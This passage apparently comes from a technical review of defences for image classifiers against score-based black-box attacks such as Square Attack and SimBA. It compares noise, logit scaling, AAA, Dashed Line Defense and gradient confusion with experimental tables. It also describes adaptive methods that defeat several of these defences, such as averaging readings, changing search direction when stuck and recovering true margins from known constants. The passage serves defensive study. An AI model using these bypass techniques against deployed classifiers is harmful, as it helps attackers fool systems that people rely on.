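Here $\nu$ is the standard deviation of the noise, *h* is the true change in loss and $L_0$ is the steepest rate at which the loss can change. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) object that this is an upper bound on the attacker's errors, when a defender needs a lower bound. The bound is also too loose to be useful, since with $\nu$ at 0.02 on a 224 by 224 colour image, it exceeds 1 even for Square Attack's 50-pixel squares.

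As a rough linear approximation, suppose every slope in that image has size 1. The noise then shifts each reading by about 7.8, while a SimBA step of 0.2 in one pixel changes the loss by 0.2. A 50 by 50 square in one colour, with 60% of its slopes pointing the same way, changes the loss by up to 50. Input noise should therefore hurt SimBA much more than Square Attack, at least until the squares get small.

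In experiments on ImageNet with up to 10,000 queries, this noise gave Square Attack a failure rate of 35.3% under an L-infinity limit of 0.05, and SimBA a failure rate of 89.1% under an L2 limit of 5. Averaging ten readings within the same query budget lowered the failure rate to 17.1% for Square Attack, but only to 86.9% for SimBA.

Input noise can change the predicted label, which lowers accuracy. Qin and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 74.9% to 73.0% on an ImageNet ResNet-50 and from 96.6% to 93.6% on a CIFAR-10 network. Fine-tuning the CIFAR-10 network on noisy images let them raise the noise to 0.05 while keeping 92.4% accuracy. This raised Square Attack's failure rate on that network from 11.6% to 37.8% against attackers who could tune their step and average up to ten readings.

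A defence can also add noise to the network's hidden features. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports that this protects better than input noise for the same loss of accuracy. A third option is to add noise to the logits. Noise in either the features or the logits can still change the label.

### Random Logit Scaling

The defence that Dashtbani and colleagues published in July 2026 multiplies all the logits by one random positive number *m*, drawn afresh for each query. The order of the classes stays the same, so the label and the accuracy do too. The ratio between two class probabilities becomes

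$$\frac{p_i'}{p_j'} = \left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^m$$

An image with probabilities of 0.60 for "cat", 0.30 for "fox" and 0.10 for "dog" has a margin of 0.30 between its top two classes. When the defence multiplies the logits by *m*, the attacker sees a margin of 0.77 with *m* at 3 and 0.14 with *m* at 0.5. If the attacker records 0.14 as its best score, many later images with smaller true margins will look worse because they are scored with a larger *m*.

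Dashtbani and colleagues compared the randomised defences on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, with an epsilon of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries. Calibration error is the average gap between a classifier's stated confidence and how often it is right:

| Defence | Change in accuracy | Calibration error | Square Attack's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.7% | 100% |
| Input noise, 0.02 | −3.4 points | 4.5% | 79.0% |
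| Feature noise | −0.6 points | 2.7% | 70.9% |
| Logit noise | −0.4 points | 2.6% | 66.2% |
| Logit scaling, *m* from 0.5 to 10 | None | 4.0% | 59.9% |
| Logit scaling, *m* from 0.5 to 1,000 | None | 4.5% | 43.1% |

Logit scaling protects best and keeps every label, but it makes the stated confidence less trustworthy. They didn't test SimBA.

Most attacks that still succeed do so almost immediately. With the widest scaling, Square Attack fooled an ImageNet ResNet-50 on 48.5% of images, averaging only 14 queries per success. Many of these images probably need no search, like those on which Meunier and colleagues fooled a model with random tiles. A defence that preserves the predicted labels can't prevent such successes, because the attacker only has to see that the label has changed.

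### What averaging achieves

Averaging is the obvious answer to randomness. Dashtbani and colleagues built it into Square Attack and attacked the same ResNet-18. These are success rates by the number of readings per image:

| Defence | 1 | 10 | 25 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, 0.02 | 57.0% | 74.2% | 94.9% | 84.9% |
| Feature noise | 58.9% | 71.6% | 84.9% | 83.9% |
| Logit noise | 56.5% | 69.9% | 87.2% | 84.4% |
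| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 40.5% | 55.5% | 62.5% | 74.1% |
| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3% | 42.5% | 75.7% | 73.2% |

(The first two columns cover 2,000 images with 1,000 iterations each, and the last two cover 1,000 images.)

When the attack averaged 25 readings for each proposal, it almost completely overcame input noise. With 100 readings it did worse, probably because a budget of 10,000 queries then allows only 100 proposals. Logit scaling resisted the attack better, but averaging cut its advantage over the other defences to about ten percentage points.

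Changing the loss could take far fewer queries than averaging. AutoAttack's DLR loss ignores any common factor in the logits, so in principle a single query would give an attacker the same value whatever *m* is, provided the service returns enough digits. Dashtbani and colleagues tested only averaging, so their results don't show how well logit scaling would defend against an attacker who uses the DLR loss.

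### AAA: reversing the slope

Random noise has an average that the attacker can recover. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, avoid randomness with a defence called AAA, which alters the logits by a fixed rule after the network has run. It divides the possible margins into intervals, 6 logits wide by default, and reverses the order within each. In its linear version, a true margin *L* becomes

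$$L' = a - (L - a)$$

where *a* is the middle of the interval. Between 0 and 6 the middle is 3, so the attacker sees a true margin of 5 as 1 and a true margin of 4 as 2. Real progress looks like a setback. A second term in the calculation pulls the stated confidence towards a calibrated value, so users get better confidence figures than before.

These are the results for a CIFAR-10 WideResNet with an epsilon of 8/255. The attack rows give the accuracy that remains after 100 and after 2,500 queries:

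| | No defence | Input noise | Adversarial training | AAA, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack | 94.8% | 91.1% | 87.0% | 94.8% |
| Calibration error | 3.5% | 6.3% | 11.0% | 2.5% |
| Square Attack | 39.4% / 0.1% | 60.8% / 49.2% | 78.3% / 67.4% | 81.4% / 80.6% |
| SimBA | 53.0% / 4.0% | 76.4% / 64.3% | 84.2% / 75.9% | 88.9% / 83.4% |

Between 100 and 2,500 queries, Square Attack gained less than one percentage point against AAA. Switching the attack to cross-entropy loss also didn't help much in a test on adversarially trained networks with AAA added.

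However, an attacker can search in the opposite direction, which lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 57.3% after 100 queries. Chen and colleagues responded with a second version that adds a sine wave to the margin, so the slope is right in some places and wrong in others. Searching in the opposite direction then left accuracy at 76.4%, but they again allowed only 100 queries.

Two papers from 2026 broke the sine version of AAA by changing direction whenever the search stalls. In Dashtbani and colleagues' test, this raised Square Attack's success rate from 45.8% to 81.4%. The average number of queries per success rose from 115 to 2,946, partly because the attack now succeeded on harder images. Chen and colleagues argue that a real attacker doesn't know which defence is running and would have to use queries to find out. That is less reassuring here, because an attacker can change direction after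 ten failures without knowing AAA's settings.

### Dashed Line Defense

Fu and colleagues designed their defence, from February 2026, to survive changes of direction. It too uses intervals 6 logits wide, but cuts each into strips 0.12 wide that follow two different rules in turn. If *b* is the bottom of the interval, the attacker sees one of

$$L_{\text{high}} = b + 1.8 + 0.7(L - b), \qquad L_{\text{low}} = b + 1.8 - 0.3(L - b)$$

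On the high branch, a better image gets a lower reading, and on the low branch a higher one. Here is a search that improves steadily:

| True margin | Branch | Margin the attacker sees |
|---|---|---|
| 5.10 | High | 5.37 |
| 5.00 | Low | 0.30 |
| 4.90 | High | 5.23 |
| 4.00 | Low | 0.60 |

The attacker happily accepts the second image and is then stuck, because every better image looks worse until one crosses the decision boundary.

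The label never changes, but the stated confidence becomes less reliable. If only two classes have non-negligible probability, a true margin of 5 means 99% confidence, but the user sees 57%. For a nearly identical image with a margin of 4.9, the user sees 99%. Fu and colleagues don't report calibration error.

They tested Square Attack with four search rules on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images, with an epsilon of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. These accuracies are for a WideResNet-50:

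| Search rule | No defence | Input noise, 0.02 | AAA, sine | AAA, linear | Dashed Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only improvements | 1.6% | 53.3% | 52.4% | 73.4% | 72.3% |
| Change direction when stuck | 5.9% | 55.7% | 36.8% | 22.2% | 71.9% |
| Accept half of the worse images | 36.4% | 53.1% | 55.8% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 56.2% | 55.9% | 61.9% | 60.9% |

(Simulated annealing accepts worse images often at first and more rarely later.)

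Changing direction no longer helps the attacker, which is an improvement over AAA. But the worst-case accuracy for Dashed Line Defense, 60.9%, comes from an attack that leaves 58.1% accuracy on an undefended network and is therefore too weak to test any defence well. The comparison also omits averaging, the best-known way to counter input noise.

A more serious problem is that the two branches never overlap. Within each interval, every reading above 1.8 comes from the high branch and every reading below it from the low one. An attacker who knows the defence's two constants can calculate the true margin from a single reading. Fu and colleagues say that the attacker can't tell the branches apart, but this holds only while the constants are secret, and none of their four search rules is designed to find them.

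They also analyse a version that picks the branch at random, but reject it because an attacker can identify the higher branch by repeating a query until two different answers appear. They say this takes five queries on average. If both branches are equally likely, the average is three, the same as for tossing a coin until both sides have come up, so the weakness is slightly worse than they thought.

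### Gradient confusion

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, October 2026) describes the newest of these defences, which uses the network's own gradients. For each query, the defence returns probabilities close to the true ones, chosen so that the gradient of the loss the attacker computes points in as different a direction as possible from the gradient of the true loss. If this changes the label, a final correction restores the original. The defence makes inference about 15% slower.

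It also changes the scores more than competing defences do. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the absolute changes in the class probabilities added up to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.33 for logit scaling and 0.28 for AAA. The intended limit was 0.5, so the later steps of the calculation evidently push many outputs past it.

With an epsilon of 0.05 and 1,000 queries, Square Attack's success rates were:

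| Network | No defence | Input noise, 0.01 | Logit scaling | AAA, sine | Gradient confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 80.5% | 47.3% | 43.4% | 30.7% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 97.9% | – | – | 26.7% | 33.8% |

Gradient confusion was clearly the best on CIFAR-10, but AAA did better on the transformer. As with logit scaling and Dashed Line Defense, there is no test against SimBA.

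Javeri and colleagues prove that, for very small random steps, the attacker's share of wrong decisions is at least the angle between the true and the apparent gradient divided by 180 degrees. On ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle during Square Attack was 25 to 28 degrees, which puts that minimum at about 15%. An attacker who is right 85% of the time should still make good progress. The theorem probably explains only part of the protection, since Square Attack takes large steps.

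One adaptive attack on the transformer averaged ten readings, and another changed direction when stuck. Against gradient confusion, they succeeded on 24.0% and 30.1% of images, compared with 33.8% for the ordinary attack. Averaging could not help, because the defence gives the same answer every time and the repeats only use up queries. The best adaptive attack reached 36.2% against logit scaling and 40.5% against AAA. Gradient confusion therefore has a small lead, but nobody has yet reported an attack designed specifically for it.

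### Detecting runs of similar queries

A service can also leave the scores unchanged and detect the attack by comparing each new query with stored ones, as in the detection tests on SimBA. Qin and colleagues point out that an attacker who leaves long gaps between queries forces the service to store and search a long history. Spreading the queries over many accounts would cause similar trouble for a service that checks each account separately. Detection combines well with randomness, because an attacker who averages out the randomness has to send the same image repeatedly. The service could also return a stored answer to an exact repeat, though the attacker might get around that with copies that differ by one brightness level in a few pixels.

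### Protecting the interface and making the classifier robust

Logit scaling, AAA, Dashed Line Defense and gradient confusion do not change the classifier's decisions, so they do not remove any adversarial examples. They only make those examples harder to find through the scores. An attacker who obtains the weights or makes the adversarial image on a substitute model can ignore these defences.

A third way around these defences is to use only the labels. Chen and colleagues ran RamBoAttack, a decision-based attack, on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. With an L2 limit of 2.5 and 2,500 queries, it reduced accuracy to 10.4%. Square Attack left accuracy at 63.5% on the same network with AAA. Since AAA changes almost no labels, RamBoAttack should do about as well with AAA as without it, and therefore much better than Square Attack. At a limit of 1.5, however, RamBoAttack left accuracy at 94.1%,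 so label-only attacks with few queries are a threat mainly when the attacker can make large changes.

Chen and colleagues warn that AAA would raise a network's score under AutoAttack without making the network more robust, which is a form of gradient masking. Even the special version of AutoAttack for randomised defences isn't enough to establish whether such a defence is robust.

An owner who also needs protection against attackers who have the model's weights can combine AAA with adversarial training, since only the adversarial training helps against them. On CIFAR-10 with an L2 limit of 2.5, an adversarially trained network kept 25.2% accuracy after 2,500 Square Attack queries, and 73.7% when AAA was added.
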